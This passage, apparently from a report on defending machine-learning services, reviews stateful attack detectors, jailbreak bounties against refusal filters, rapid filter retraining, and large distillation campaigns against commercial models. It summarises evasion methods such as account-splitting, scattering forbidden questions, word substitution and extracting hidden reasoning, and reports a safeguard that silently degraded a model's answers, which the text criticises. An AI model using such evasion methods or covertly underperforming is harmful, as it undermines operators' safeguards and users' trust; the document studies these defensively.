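A detector that checks each account separately starts with an empty history whenever the attacker opens a new account. To test how much this matters, Li, Shan and colleagues (2020) ran attacks against the detector of Chen and colleagues. They report in *Blacklight* that it flagged under 2% of an attack's queries, and that attackers who continued after each alarm succeeded in 78% to 100% of cases.

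This agrees with the earlier result, since one alarm for every 51 queries is just under 2%. Chen and colleagues had counted each alarm as a lost account, and assumed that every new account would require something from the attacker, such as a valid credit card or phone number. Li and colleagues assumed that attackers have plenty of accounts, so counted the queries that still received an answer. The older detector's usefulness therefore depends largely on how hard it is for attackers to get new accounts, which neither experiment measured.

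Blacklight compares every query with the stored queries of all users. Comparing the images directly would be too slow, as checking one image against a million stored images took 23 minutes on the researchers' server. Blacklight instead makes a short fingerprint of each image. It first rounds the pixel values so that tiny changes disappear. It then cuts the image into overlapping strips and uses a value that only the defender knows to turn each strip into a code that nobody can practically reverse. It keeps 50 of these codes as the fingerprint. Blacklight flags a new image if it shares more than a set number of codes with any stored image.

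The service then refuses that query but leaves the account open. If the alarm is false, an honest user loses one answer, and an attacker gains nothing by switching accounts.

Li and colleagues ran five attacks on models that classify digits, traffic signs and two sets of photographs, and stopped any attack that had not succeeded after 100,000 queries. Blacklight detected all five, usually within two to six queries. For four of the attacks, it flagged over 90% of the queries. The fifth starts from a quite different image, and Blacklight took up to 40 queries on average to detect it and flagged a little over 60% of its queries on digits and traffic signs. None of the attacks succeeded when flagged queries were refused. Li and colleagues also simulated attacks far more efficient than any known one, and Blacklight detected 81% to 100% of them.

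Similarity between queries is less useful for detecting attacks when the inputs are programs. In malware detection, the attacker alters a harmful program until the model classifies it as harmless. The model classifies a program by its features, such as the system functions it calls. Each feature is either present or absent, so the attacker can't make the tiny adjustments that are possible with an image. *MalProtect* (Rashid and Such, 2023) tested three earlier kinds of stateful detector on Android and Windows malware, and in most cases over 60% of the attacks still succeeded.

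Their own detector, MalProtect, keeps the last 10,000 queries across all users and calculates six scores for each new query. These measure the query's similarity to earlier ones, the number of features it has, and how well it fits the pattern of ordinary programs. A small model combines the scores to predict whether an attack is in progress. If it predicts an attack, the system answers "malware", which looks to the attacker like an ordinary failure. At most about 18% of attacks succeeded when the attacker had only the target model's answers, and at most about 20% when the attacker also had its training data. The similarity scores influenced the predictions less than a score for how unusual the program was.

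Rashid and Such also designed an attack that used full knowledge of how MalProtect works, and it did not do significantly better. Given how much Carlini and Wagner's second attempt changed their result, I would want other researchers to attack MalProtect before relying on it against an attacker with that knowledge.

### Detecting extraction from the distances between queries

Someone copying a model does not need to search around one image, so the queries may not be near-copies of each other. *PRADA* (2018), by Juuti and colleagues, describes a detector that measures how closely the distances between queries fit a bell curve, using a standard statistic called the Shapiro-Wilk score, and raises an alarm when the fit is too poor. For honest users of a digit model and a traffic-sign model, the distances roughly followed a bell curve. The extraction attacks known at the time generated artificial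 images from a few real ones, which produced many distances of the same size, and so spikes in the curve.

The method works less well when the copier sends ordinary pictures. *D-ADD* (2025) reports a simulation in which the copier sent pictures of clothing to a model that identifies digits, and photographs from a collection covering 100 kinds of object to a model that identifies ten. The scores were only slightly lower than for honest queries. This result is the practical counterpart of Karchmer's theorem about copying with innocent-looking queries. According to *D-ADD*, protecting models effectively against the latest extraction attacks, in a way that companies could easily deploy, is still an unsolved problem.

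When Rashid and Such tried *PRADA*'s method on malware, it had a high false positive rate on nearly all their data. A later detector, SEAT, which looks for similarity between queries, did better on images. According to Hooda and colleagues, SEAT could force an attacker to open as many as 65 accounts to copy one model.

### The trade-off between detection and false positives

The upper limits that Hooda and colleagues derived for stateful detectors come from a simple argument. Suppose a detector flags two images as suspiciously similar when the distance between them is at most t, and honest images are M apart on average. By a standard rule of probability, Markov's inequality, at most a share M ÷ t of honest pairs can be further apart than t. All the other honest pairs cause false alarms. If the defender accepts a false positive rate of F per pair, then:

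t ≤ M ÷ (1 − F)

The detector catches an attack query only if its distance from an earlier query is at most t, so the detection rate cannot exceed the share of attack queries within M ÷ (1 − F) of an earlier query. The full theorem adds a factor for how unevenly the feature vectors stretch or shrink distances between images.

This limit is loose. With F at 0.1%, it allows a threshold as large as the average distance between honest images. Li and colleagues found that successive attack queries were 20 to 380 times closer together than honest images, so the theorem does not rule out near-perfect detection of the attacks they tested. The limit is tighter when honest inputs resemble each other or when attackers make larger changes.

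F also refers to a single pair of images, but a detector with a shared history compares each query with many stored images. If it stores a million images, a false-match rate of one in a billion pairs gives each honest query about a 0.1% chance of a false alarm. Sharing the history among all users makes it harder to escape detection by switching accounts, but it requires a far more precise similarity test.

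Hooda and colleagues checked the trade-off using the fingerprints of two detectors, Blacklight and PIHA, on up to a million images from each of two collections. Every increase in the detection rate brought more false positives, and the trade-off got worse as the attacker's changes grew. But larger changes gave the attacker less accurate information about how to fool the model, so an attacker who avoids detection this way makes slower progress.

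### How easy standard attacks are to catch

Even simple detectors can catch attacks that make no effort to hide. In *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses*, Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) tested three detectors, each with a memory of only 50 queries, against two attacks using CIFAR-10 photographs. One attack could use the model's internal values, while the other could use only its answers. They ran each attack 100 times on an ordinary model and on one with adversarial training. Without a detector, every run succeeded, after an average of 7 to 72 queries. The table shows how many of 100 runs each detector caught before the attack succeeded.

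| Detector | Ordinary model, internal values | Ordinary model, answers only | Adversarially trained model, internal values | Adversarially trained model, answers only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest pixel difference | 65 | 66 | 94 | 76 |
| Simple similarity code | 51 | 83 | 87 | 92 |
| Blacklight | 59 | 76 | 93 | 87 |

The detectors did worst when the attack succeeded almost immediately. When attackers with access to the internal values beat the detector on the ordinary model, they nearly always did so in the first round, before it had anything to compare. Adversarial training slowed the attacks, which gave the detectors more to compare. A model that is only somewhat harder to fool can therefore make a detector considerably more useful.

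Blacklight did worse when Eykholt and colleagues adapted the attacks to it. It still caught between 67 and 86 of 100 runs with the milder adaptations, but almost none with the strongest. A 2023 paper by Feng and others, which they cite, found that adaptive attackers could defeat several stateful detectors.

Eykholt and colleagues nevertheless think that their field judges defences too harshly. Researchers expect a defence to withstand every conceivable attacker, but they accept attacks that require unlimited queries and inside knowledge. One published attack aimed to hide improper access to hospital records from a detector. Eykholt and colleagues estimate that the attacker would have to know of 24,700 record accesses from a single week, although a doctor sees around 20 patients a day. They also point out that adapting to a detector takes extra queries, and that a wrong guess about how it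 works can alert the defender.

This objection is a good reason to measure the resources an attacker needs to evade a detector. It is a weaker reason to stop testing against adaptive attackers, because someone who finds an easy way around a detector can share it with people who could not have found it themselves. Chen and colleagues adapted attacks to their detector and then counted the accounts those attacks would use up.

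### From images to language models

Blacklight and the detector of Chen and colleagues were designed for images, and both teams left other kinds of input to future work. Chen and colleagues noted that each new field would need its own way of measuring similarity. Older detectors did poorly on malware, which shows how badly a method can do when it is applied to a different kind of input.

Similarity is harder to use as a signal with text. Thousands of customers may send prompts that differ only in a name or a date because they use the same app, which fills in a template. A detector that flags near-copies would flag them all. An attacker can also reword a forbidden request completely without changing its meaning. And someone who copies a working jailbreak from a website sends it only once, so there is no series of similar attempts for a stateful detector to find.

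A filter that judges each prompt or answer separately avoids the problem of similarity but has the same weaknesses as the detectors that Carlini and Wagner tested. Eykholt and colleagues see the same pattern in defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a language model processes. Developers add filters before and after the model, and others find ways past them.

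### Real traffic and real attackers

Attacks are far more common in these experiments than in most real services. Rashid and Such varied the share of adversarial examples among the queries from 10% to 90%, and half of the remaining queries were ordinary malware. When so few queries are harmless, a detector can score well by raising the alarm most of the time. In their test, the method from *PRADA* had high accuracy on some of the data even though it misjudged many harmless programs. If 1 query in 100,000 were adversarial, almost all of the same detector's alarms would be false.

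The honest queries also come from research collections, which are small compared with real traffic. Eykholt and colleagues ran Blacklight on 117,577 photographs of landmarks and got no false alarms. This result is statistically compatible with a false positive rate of up to about 1 in 39,000, or about 250 false alarms a day for a service with 10 million daily requests. Real users also behave in ways that a collection of different photographs does not reproduce. When a picture goes viral, thousands of people may upload the same file within an hour, and a detector with a shared history could flag nearly all of them.

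A simulated attacker continues until it succeeds or reaches a limit set by the researchers, whereas a person may give up when the attack becomes too expensive. Chen and colleagues estimated that creating one adversarial image while completely avoiding their detector would cost about $1,500 in query fees, compared with about $20 without a detector. The higher cost would discourage a prankster but perhaps not someone who expects to earn much more from the attack. If the service kept queries for 100 hours instead of keeping a fixed number, avoiding detection could take over a year.

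None of the tests included a human responder. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, the service closed an average of 288 accounts during one of the standard attacks, all for sending variations of the same picture. It never compared the closed accounts with each other. An employee reviewing the bans might have noticed the repeated picture after the first few, and could then have looked for other links between the accounts.

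## Tests of automated responses

### Refusing the request

Most tests of detectors stop once the detector raises an alarm, or assume a simple response such as closing the account. For language models, the usual automated response is to refuse the request. Anthropic, the US company that makes the Claude models, has tested its refusal filters unusually hard, partly by paying outsiders to break them.

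*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes two filters based on a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden content. Explaining the properties of household chemicals is permitted, for example, but explaining how to purify restricted ones is not. A language model uses the list to write example requests and answers of both kinds, and other programs translate them or rewrite them in the style of known jailbreaks. After training on these examples, one filter checks the user's prompt. The other scores the answer after each token (a word or part of a word) as the model writes it, and cuts the answer off if the score passes a threshold.

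The study's two main results come from different versions of this system. Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype, and about 183 took an active part. It offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, meaning one method that gets detailed answers to nearly all forbidden questions in a field. The participants tried to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In an estimated total of more than 3,000 hours, nobody submitted a jailbreak that got answers to all ten with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. But the prototype also refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude's public website, which made it unusable as a product.

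One report seemed to succeed because a software error had let up to 128 more tokens, roughly 100 words, reach the user after the filter flagged the answer. Many of the partial successes exploited the scoring. Some participants reworded a question until it was nearly harmless, and others got very long answers that happened to contain items on the grader's list. The test may therefore overstate how much dangerous information leaked. It could also understate what a determined attacker can do, because participants earned their money once an answer had half the full detail and had little reason to go further.

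The later version refused far less, but in the same study it faced only automated attacks. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a summary on the company's website, 86% of 10,000 synthetic jailbreaks succeeded against the model alone and 4.4% against the model with filters. The filters needed 23.7% more computing. Refusals of real conversations rose by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 in a sample of 5,000, which was not statistically significant. Sharma and colleagues found a more noticeable increase for questions about chemistry, so the added refusals mainly affect people with an honest interest in the subject.

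A fixed set of 10,000 prompts does not adapt to the filter, so in February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to spend a week trying to get a filtered model to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Anthropic counted 339 participants, over 300,000 exchanges and about 3,700 hours of work. Nobody got through all eight in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two days. *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*, by HackerOne, which ran the challenge with Anthropic, lists one universal jailbreak, one borderline case and two participants who combined several jailbreaks.

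Two conditions made the challenge easier than a real attack. An automated grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, which a real attacker could learn only by following the instructions. Anthropic also left the filters unchanged all week. But a real attacker could take months and would not report a success.

### The second generation of filters

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, studied how people got past the older filters. Some scattered a forbidden question in harmless pieces through a longer text. Others had the model replace dangerous words with innocent ones, so that the filter on the answer did not flag it. These attacks also made the model less capable. Its score on a set of difficult science questions fell from 74% to 49% with one attack and to 32% with another. An attacker may therefore get a poor answer, although Cunningham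 and colleagues expect that attackers can find methods that reduce the model's capability less.

Their new design judges the answer together with the prompt. A probe, which is a simple formula applied to the numbers the model computes while it writes, checks all traffic with almost no extra computation. It sends about 5.5% of traffic to a larger filter, and the two scores together determine whether the system refuses. The theorem by Ball and colleagues concerns prompt filters with much less computing power than the model, so it does not directly cover such a probe, which reuses the model's own computation.

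The table compares four designs. A jailbreak counts as high-risk if it got the model to answer more than five of the eight test questions in at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| Design | High-risk jailbreaks found | Attempts | Share of real traffic refused | Computing needed, relative to the old design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filters for prompt and answer (old design) | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% | 100% |
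| One filter that reads both together | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% | 150% |
| Small filter, then a larger one | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% | 28% |
| Probe, then a larger filter | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5% |

The final design clearly uses much less computing than the old one. Anthropic says it adds about 1% to the computing the model itself uses. The gain in security is less certain, because the testers found so few jailbreaks and because the questions, the rewards and the models behind the filters varied between tests. If the final design were as weak as the old one, the testers would be expected to find about 3.7 jailbreaks in 198,000 attempts, and the chance of finding one or none would be about 12%.

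Nobody found a universal jailbreak for the final design in 1,736 hours of testing. Testers in the bounty programme had also found none for the design with a small and a larger filter, but experts outside the programme found one with automated tools and a lot of effort. An unclaimed bounty therefore doesn't prove that a filter is secure.

Anthropic describes the new refusal rate of 0.05% as an 87% reduction from the original 0.38%. But when Cunningham and colleagues set up the old design again for comparison, it refused only 0.073% of real traffic. The new probe design refuses about a third less than that, so most of the reduction must come from something other than the design, perhaps the choice of threshold. The 0.05% rate comes from a shadow deployment, in which the filter judged a month of real traffic in the background.

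Even a 0.05% refusal rate affects many legitimate users if attacks are rare. On the imaginary service with 10 million requests a day, of which 100 are hostile, the filter would refuse 5,000 requests, and at least 98% of them would be legitimate. Each mistaken refusal deprives a user of one answer, which is much less harmful than losing an account.

Refusals become more common when filters cover more subjects. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, has filters for cybersecurity as well as biology and chemistry, and passes flagged requests to an older and less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8. In Anthropic's early data, quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, more than 95% of sessions had no such switch. The remaining share, under 5%, isn't comparable with the 0.05% because a session can contain many requests. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is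 the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* reports that asking "What is protein?" triggered a switch.

### Retraining a filter from a few examples

Since some attacks will get through, a company can also try to make sure that each works only briefly. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, tested filters that learn from the first few jailbreaks somebody notices. Their procedure has three steps:

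1. The company finds a successful jailbreak in its records.
2. A language model writes up to 1,000 variations on it, each aimed at a different harmful request.
3. The company retrains the filter on these variations, mixed with ordinary prompts.

*Rapid Response: Mitigating LLM Jailbreaks with a Few Examples* tested automated updates to filters against six kinds of jailbreak on three language models. After one example of each kind, the best method reduced the success rate of new attacks of the same form by 99.6%. For altered forms that the filter had not seen, such as requests in Morse code when it had learned from requests in a cipher, the reduction was 93.6%. If 1,000 attacks had succeeded before the update, about 4 of the familiar form would still succeed, compared with 64 of the altered form.

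The altered attacks were still related to the known ones. Peng and colleagues did not test the filter against a completely new type of attack, and an attacker whose old method has stopped working has a strong reason to look for one.

The choice of method mattered a lot. Filters that search for fixed patterns of text did well on familiar attacks but much worse on altered ones. The best method let through about 12% of all attacks without the generated variations and about 1.3% with the full number of them. Refusals of ordinary prompts hardly increased, but the researchers acknowledged that this result probably looked better than it should have, because the filter had trained on prompts from the same collection they used to measure it.

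The experiment does not test the hardest part, noticing that a jailbreak has succeeded. Peng and colleagues assumed that the company can recognise harmful answers afterwards, and treated another language model's classifications as correct. They did not measure how long discovery and retraining would take in a working company. The attack keeps working during that time, so they consider rapid response inadequate on its own where a single answer could cause great harm. It is better suited to cases where the attacker needs many exchanges over a long period, or where people first try a new jailbreak on something trivial, such as a swear word.

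Anthropic said its public challenge left out some of its defences, including quick updates. In normal operation, it said, it could watch for users who repeatedly set off the filters, investigate them and update the filters if necessary. Even if the retraining is automatic, investigating those users is work for a human responder.

### Slowing or altering the answers

Refusing individual requests does little to stop model extraction, because each request may be harmless on its own. The model's owner can instead slow the copying or make the copy worse.

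The proof-of-work scheme slows copying with puzzles that get harder as an account extracts more. If an honest customer's puzzle takes one second and a copier's takes 100 seconds, a copier who wants 16,000 answers needs about 18 days on one computer, but less than five hours on 100 computers. The scheme therefore makes copying more expensive without preventing it, and deters only people for whom the copy is worth less than the computing.

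The puzzles also delay honest customers. A second of computation matters little on a server, but can be noticeable on an old phone or in an app that needs an immediate answer. A researcher with unusual data may get hard puzzles because unusual queries reveal more about the model. Unlike a refusal or a ban, a puzzle only delays the correct answer for a customer whom the system misjudges.

If the owner alters the output instead, the answer arrives on time but is less accurate. The owner can withhold, round or distort a classifier's confidence score without changing its verdict. A customer who only wants to sort email would not be affected, but a bank that bases interest rates on the predicted risk of default would set the wrong rates.

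Randomly changing the score gives limited protection against copying. If the owner adds fresh noise to every answer, a copier can send the same query 100 times and average the results, which reduces the noise to a tenth. The owner can prevent this by always giving the same altered answer to the same query. Even with fresh noise, averaging takes 100 times as many queries, and a stateful detector can easily spot the repeats.

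Changing the model's answer itself does more damage to an attacker's copy of the model, but it is dangerous if the detector has flagged a legitimate user. A doctor who gets a deliberately false answer from a diagnostic model may act on it, whereas one who gets no answer knows to look elsewhere. A language model's whole product is its text, so any change large enough to spoil a copy also gives worse text to a customer who was wrongly flagged.

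### Visible and silent responses

A visible refusal gives the attacker information. Suppose a filter gives each prompt a score between 0 and 1 and refuses everything above a secret threshold. An attacker who can adjust a prompt's score and see whether it is refused can halve the range of possible thresholds with every attempt. Ten attempts would locate the threshold to within about a thousandth. Real prompts are harder to control, but evasion by repeated queries works on the same principle.

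A silent response withholds that signal, as MalProtect's answer of "malware" does. A language model can also give a weaker answer without any notice that it is weaker. The attacker must then judge every answer, which is slow for a chemical procedure but easy for a computer program that either runs or doesn't. An attacker with two accounts can also send the same request from both and compare the answers. Silent responses therefore protect best when answers are hard to check, but honest users are also least able to notice a bad answer in those cases.

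In June 2026, Anthropic tried a safeguard that acted without telling the user. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes the system card for Fable 5, Anthropic's description of the model and its safeguards. When a request appeared to concern the development of advanced language models, the system would make Claude less effective, for example by modifying the prompt or adjusting the model's internal values. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. Its safeguards for cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and distillation were visible to users.

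Researchers objected immediately. Willison disliked the idea of a model that "silently corrupts its replies" to slow down research that might conflict with Anthropic's goals. Understanding AI reported a fear that academics could no longer measure the model's abilities reliably, since they could not know whether they had tested the full model. Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* reported that users also worried they had paid for work the model had deliberately done badly. The system card did describe the restriction, although Engadget wrote that Anthropic had not documented it. But users couldn't see when it applied to them, so even people the safeguard never affected had reason to be suspicious of a poor answer.

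Within days, Anthropic apologised and made the safeguard visible. Fortune (2026) reported that flagged requests now switch openly to Opus 4.8 and that software using the model receives a reason. According to the company's explanation, which the forum user frb reproduced in *Anthropic makes Fable 5's invisible safeguards visible after backlash*, attackers can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time. Anthropic said it could aim an invisible one more narrowly and release it quickly with very few false positives.

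This argument is plausible. If attackers will test where the line is, the company has to draw it with a margin, and some honest requests will fall inside that margin. But nobody outside the company can check a claim of few false positives when the people affected don't know they were affected. The writer who asked about protein could publish the mistake because the switch was visible, and the same question later got a normal answer. With a silent safeguard, the company would lose this source of corrections and have to find its errors itself, for instance by having staff review a random sample of flagged requests.

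Chen and colleagues proposed one compromise, a random delay before a ban, which hides which query raised the alarm but not the ban itself. Another is for a company to refuse openly without giving a reason. This reveals less to an attacker but leaves an honest developer guessing what to change.

### Learning from the attacker

Retraining after each attack works only if the model learns the right things from the new data. Hoffman (2021), in *Making AI Work for Cyber Defense*, a paper for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), examined this condition for defences such as antivirus programs and intrusion detectors. These defences have to keep learning because malware and normal network behaviour keep changing. But some of the data necessarily come from attackers, who can choose what to supply. An intruder might, for example, stay quietly in a network until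 the detector has learned to treat the intruder's activity as normal.

Hoffman argues that the obvious remedies conflict with each other. Adversarial training makes a model harder to deceive, but often less accurate on ordinary attacks. In most products this trades accuracy for security, but in an antivirus program it trades detection of ordinary malware for detection of malware disguised to fool that particular model. Close supervision of each update makes poisoning harder, but also delays the adaptation that continuous learning is meant to provide.

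If a vendor updates one model with data from all its clients, an attacker who controls a small company's network may be able to weaken the protection of a government department that uses the same model. Hoffman cites a reported case in which somebody uploaded altered ransomware to VirusTotal, a malware collection that many antivirus companies share, possibly to poison their training data. Nobody established the motive or showed that a product became worse.

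Rapid response has the same weakness in principle. If an attacker writes jailbreaks that closely resemble nurses' questions about drug doses, a filter that retrains on them without review may learn to refuse nurses. Peng and colleagues acknowledged that attackers who know about the method might be able to exploit it, and called for more research. In their experiment, all the examples were genuine jailbreaks from known methods, so the filter was never trained on misleading data.

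Hoffman also warned that training a model on artificial attacks can prepare it for the wrong ones. The generated variations in *Rapid Response* helped against altered attacks, but the researchers had devised those alterations themselves. Only data from real attacks could show whether attackers alter their methods in similar ways.

One partial solution is to limit what a model can learn. A "monotonic" malware classifier counts only signs that a file is harmful, so an attacker can't lower the score by adding harmless-looking material. Such classifiers are less accurate overall, but the defender knows they resist this particular trick. Microsoft's antivirus service used three of them alongside other defences when Hoffman wrote.

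### Six ways an automated response can fail

The evidence is much stronger for some failures than for others.

| Failure | Evidence | Measured or argued |
|---|---|---|
| The response misses the attack | 4.4% of synthetic jailbreaks succeeded; one universal jailbreak in the public challenge | Measured in tests |
| It hits the wrong target | Refusal rates from 44% down to 0.05% | Refusals measured; harm to the people refused not measured |
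| It reveals the defence | Anthropic's reasons for silent safeguards | Argued for language models; these tests did not compare visible and silent responses |
| It learns from poisoned data | Spam campaigns against Gmail; the VirusTotal uploads | Attempts observed; effect on rapidly retrained filters only argued |
| It comes too late | Up to 128 tokens delivered after a flag | One error measured; delay before retraining not measured |
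| The shutdown itself denies service | Reasoning from how filters and bans work | Argued |

Researchers could fairly easily measure how much attackers learn from a visible refusal. They could give two groups of paid attackers the same model and filter, show one group open refusals and give the other silently weakened answers, and compare how long each group takes to get past the filter. The public challenge does not allow this comparison because all participants had the same grader.

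The last failure in the table occurs when an attacker sets off the alarm deliberately. If a system refuses to discuss any document that contains forbidden text, an attacker can add such text to a shared document and stop everyone who works on that document from using the system for it. Blocking a network address can likewise shut out all the people who share it. Attackers gain more from triggering responses that shut down more at once. If a rule takes a whole model offline after an alarm, anybody who can cause that alarm can interrupt the service for every customer. The company could have the program limit only the suspicious requests and let a person decide on a wider shutdown, but the attack may continue while that person investigates.

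## Copying campaigns observed on commercial AI models

In distillation, one model learns from another's outputs. Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from an industry body, describes it as a cheap way to pass skills from a large "teacher" model to a smaller "student". Developers routinely do this with their own models. In 2026, several US companies reported large campaigns of adversarial distillation, in which others copied their models without permission. Unlike the simulated attackers in laboratory tests, the people behind these campaigns had a commercial aim, continued for weeks or months, and changed their methods when the companies responded.

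The accusations go back to 2024. According to Just Security, a journal of law and security policy, Microsoft researchers saw people allegedly linked to DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, taking large amounts of data from the models of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. In February 2026, Google reported that "commercially motivated" actors had tried to imitate its Gemini model by sending it thousands of prompts, according to The Deep View's *OpenAI, Google sound alarm on model cloning*. Google said it had countered frequent attacks of this kind, but it did not name any group.

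### Linking 24,000 accounts

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to obtain over 16 million answers from Claude. It attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the developers used proxy networks that resell it.

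The campaigns were hard to detect from a single request. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that tells Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its conclusions with complete reasoning, which any business customer might write. The campaigns became visible because hundreds of coordinated accounts sent tens of thousands of variations on such a prompt, all aimed at the same narrow skill. The requests also concentrated on skills especially valuable for training another model, such as writing code and using software tools.

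Anthropic used different evidence to link the accounts in each campaign. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent synchronised traffic in identical patterns, and Anthropic traced them to particular researchers at the company through request metadata (technical details sent along with the text). Moonshot's campaign was harder to recognise as one operation because it used several types of account and several routes to Claude, but its request metadata matched the public profiles of senior staff. For MiniMax, Anthropic compared the timing of the traffic with the company's published product plans. Anthropic also correlated network addresses, and in some cases other companies had seen the same actors on their platforms.

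The 24,000 accounts averaged about 667 exchanges each, but Moonshot used only hundreds of them, and these must have averaged at least 3,400 each. A detector that judged every account separately would have had a better chance against Moonshot than against the other two.

Banning accounts one at a time did little to stop the copying because new accounts replaced the banned ones. One proxy network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed copying requests with requests from unrelated customers. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

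Anthropic did not give start or end dates for the three campaigns or explain what finally stopped them. It detected MiniMax's campaign while the copying was still under way, before MiniMax had released the model it was training, and described the view this provided as unprecedented. That suggests Anthropic had usually discovered such campaigns later.

### Larger campaigns after the first disclosure

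In its September threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), Anthropic attributed over 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba, the Chinese technology group, more than nine times the February total for three companies. It attributed over 23 million to Moonshot in the same months, and over 12 million to DeepSeek in 14 days of July. Better detection may explain part of the increase, but the measures Anthropic had announced in February did not end the copying.

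Alibaba reached Claude through two main pools of accounts. The first had nearly 5,000 accounts, which used disposable email addresses, virtual payment cards and home internet connections to hide who was behind them. When Anthropic banned this pool, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to the second. Some of the accounts also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, a Chinese phone maker, so competitors were apparently buying access from the same proxy services.

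Anthropic now tries to find out which organisation is behind a proxy network before acting, so that it can remove the accounts together. The copying continues while it investigates. At its busiest, Alibaba's campaign collected nearly 3 million exchanges a day, or about 125,000 an hour. At that rate, a two-hour investigation would let through more exchanges than the 150,000 that Anthropic had attributed to DeepSeek in February. But if Anthropic bans too early, it may remove only the accounts it has already found and prompt the operators to switch to the others.

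Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek also secretly forwarded some of their own customers' requests to Claude and collected the answers for training. In one ten-day period, Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 accounts, most of which appeared to be in Singapore and Japan. Karchmer's theorem about copying with innocent-looking queries concerns queries that the copier has carefully designed, but these were genuine questions from people who thought they were talking to a different model. To detect this kind of copying, the defender has to rely on the accounts, the route the requests took, and anything the copier added to them.

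Some copiers obtained part of their data without needing an account. According to Anthropic, SenseTime, another Chinese AI company, bought records of conversations with Claude from data vendors. The vendors had obtained them from apps and services that pass users' requests to Claude. MiniMax ran its own proxy service through a shell company, and Anthropic infers that it did so to collect conversations for training. Banning a reseller's accounts stops it from collecting more conversations, but it can still sell those it has stored.

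Zhipu, known outside China as Z.ai, tried to copy the cybersecurity skills of Claude Fable 5. It gave up on that model after the safeguards made its results worse. Anthropic then saw Zhipu employees continue the copying on the older Claude Opus 4.6 and another US company's model, expressly because they judged the safeguards there to be weaker.

### Hidden reasoning and the July campaign against OpenAI

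In many of the campaigns, attackers wanted Claude's reasoning as well as its answers. A modern language model writes out its reasoning in intermediate steps before it answers. Companies usually hide these steps or show customers a summary, partly because the full text is good training material for a competitor's model. Attackers nevertheless extracted hidden reasoning through the models' own interfaces.

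Anthropic reports that one lab searched for ways to do this by sending over 12,000 test requests, each with a different technique. Claude's safeguards rejected the vast majority. The lab then ran a larger campaign using the techniques that had worked. Tests of refusal filters had not established how much real attackers learn from seeing which requests fail. This case does not measure that either, but at least one attacker ran the kind of systematic search that visible refusals make possible.

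OpenAI described a similar campaign on 30 September 2026. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*, it began at a low volume on 1 July. On 24 and 25 July, OpenAI saw 16,000 requests with an extraction pattern from over 4,000 users, about four requests each. The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities* reports that the company then looked for related patterns in other prompts and found a cluster of more than 15,000 users. OpenAI says it had fully disrupted this cluster by 28 July.

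That was three days after the spike but almost four weeks after the first activity. Neither news report gives the date OpenAI first noticed the campaign, so its investigators may have needed three days or much longer. OpenAI said the attempts were "not necessarily successful", but Tom's Hardware points out that it did not give a success rate, name the targeted models, or say how many of the users had links to Moonshot.

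OpenAI banned or restricted fraudulent accounts and made it harder to open new ones. Partner companies helped disrupt accounts whose traffic passed through their services. OpenAI also fixed a technical weakness that could have exposed hidden reasoning. Independent researchers had tested systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in early July and told the companies about related weaknesses. After the companies acknowledged the report, the researchers could no longer carry out the same attacks. A fix like this works against every account, including those that nobody has linked to a campaign.

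The table shows how differently the attackers spread their requests. The averages are simple divisions, so they are approximate.

| Campaign | Period | Requests | Accounts | Average per account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax against Claude | Disclosed in February 2026 | Over 16 million | About 24,000 | 667 |
| Xiaomi against Claude | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | Over 1,500 | 270 |
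| Zhipu against Claude, one operation | 10 days in June | 770,609 | 273 | 2,800 |
| Alibaba against Claude, busiest day | Between May and July | Nearly 3 million | Over 3,500 | 860 in one day |
| Moonshot against Claude, relayed customers | 10 days | Almost 300,000 | 5,380 | 56 |
| Extraction attempts against OpenAI | 24 and 25 July | 16,000 | Over 4,000 | 4 |

No single per-account limit would stop all of these campaigns without also blocking many honest customers. A limit of 1,000 requests a day would not have affected an average Alibaba account on its busiest day, and an honest developer's program can easily send that many. The accounts that sent four requests to OpenAI stood out only because their requests had a recognisable pattern. Under the account-splitting model described earlier, neither these accounts nor Moonshot's relay accounts would be likely to set off an alarm individually.

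### Switching routes when blocked

The US government treated the campaigns as a national security matter. In September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI published a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*, which names six companies: DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai.

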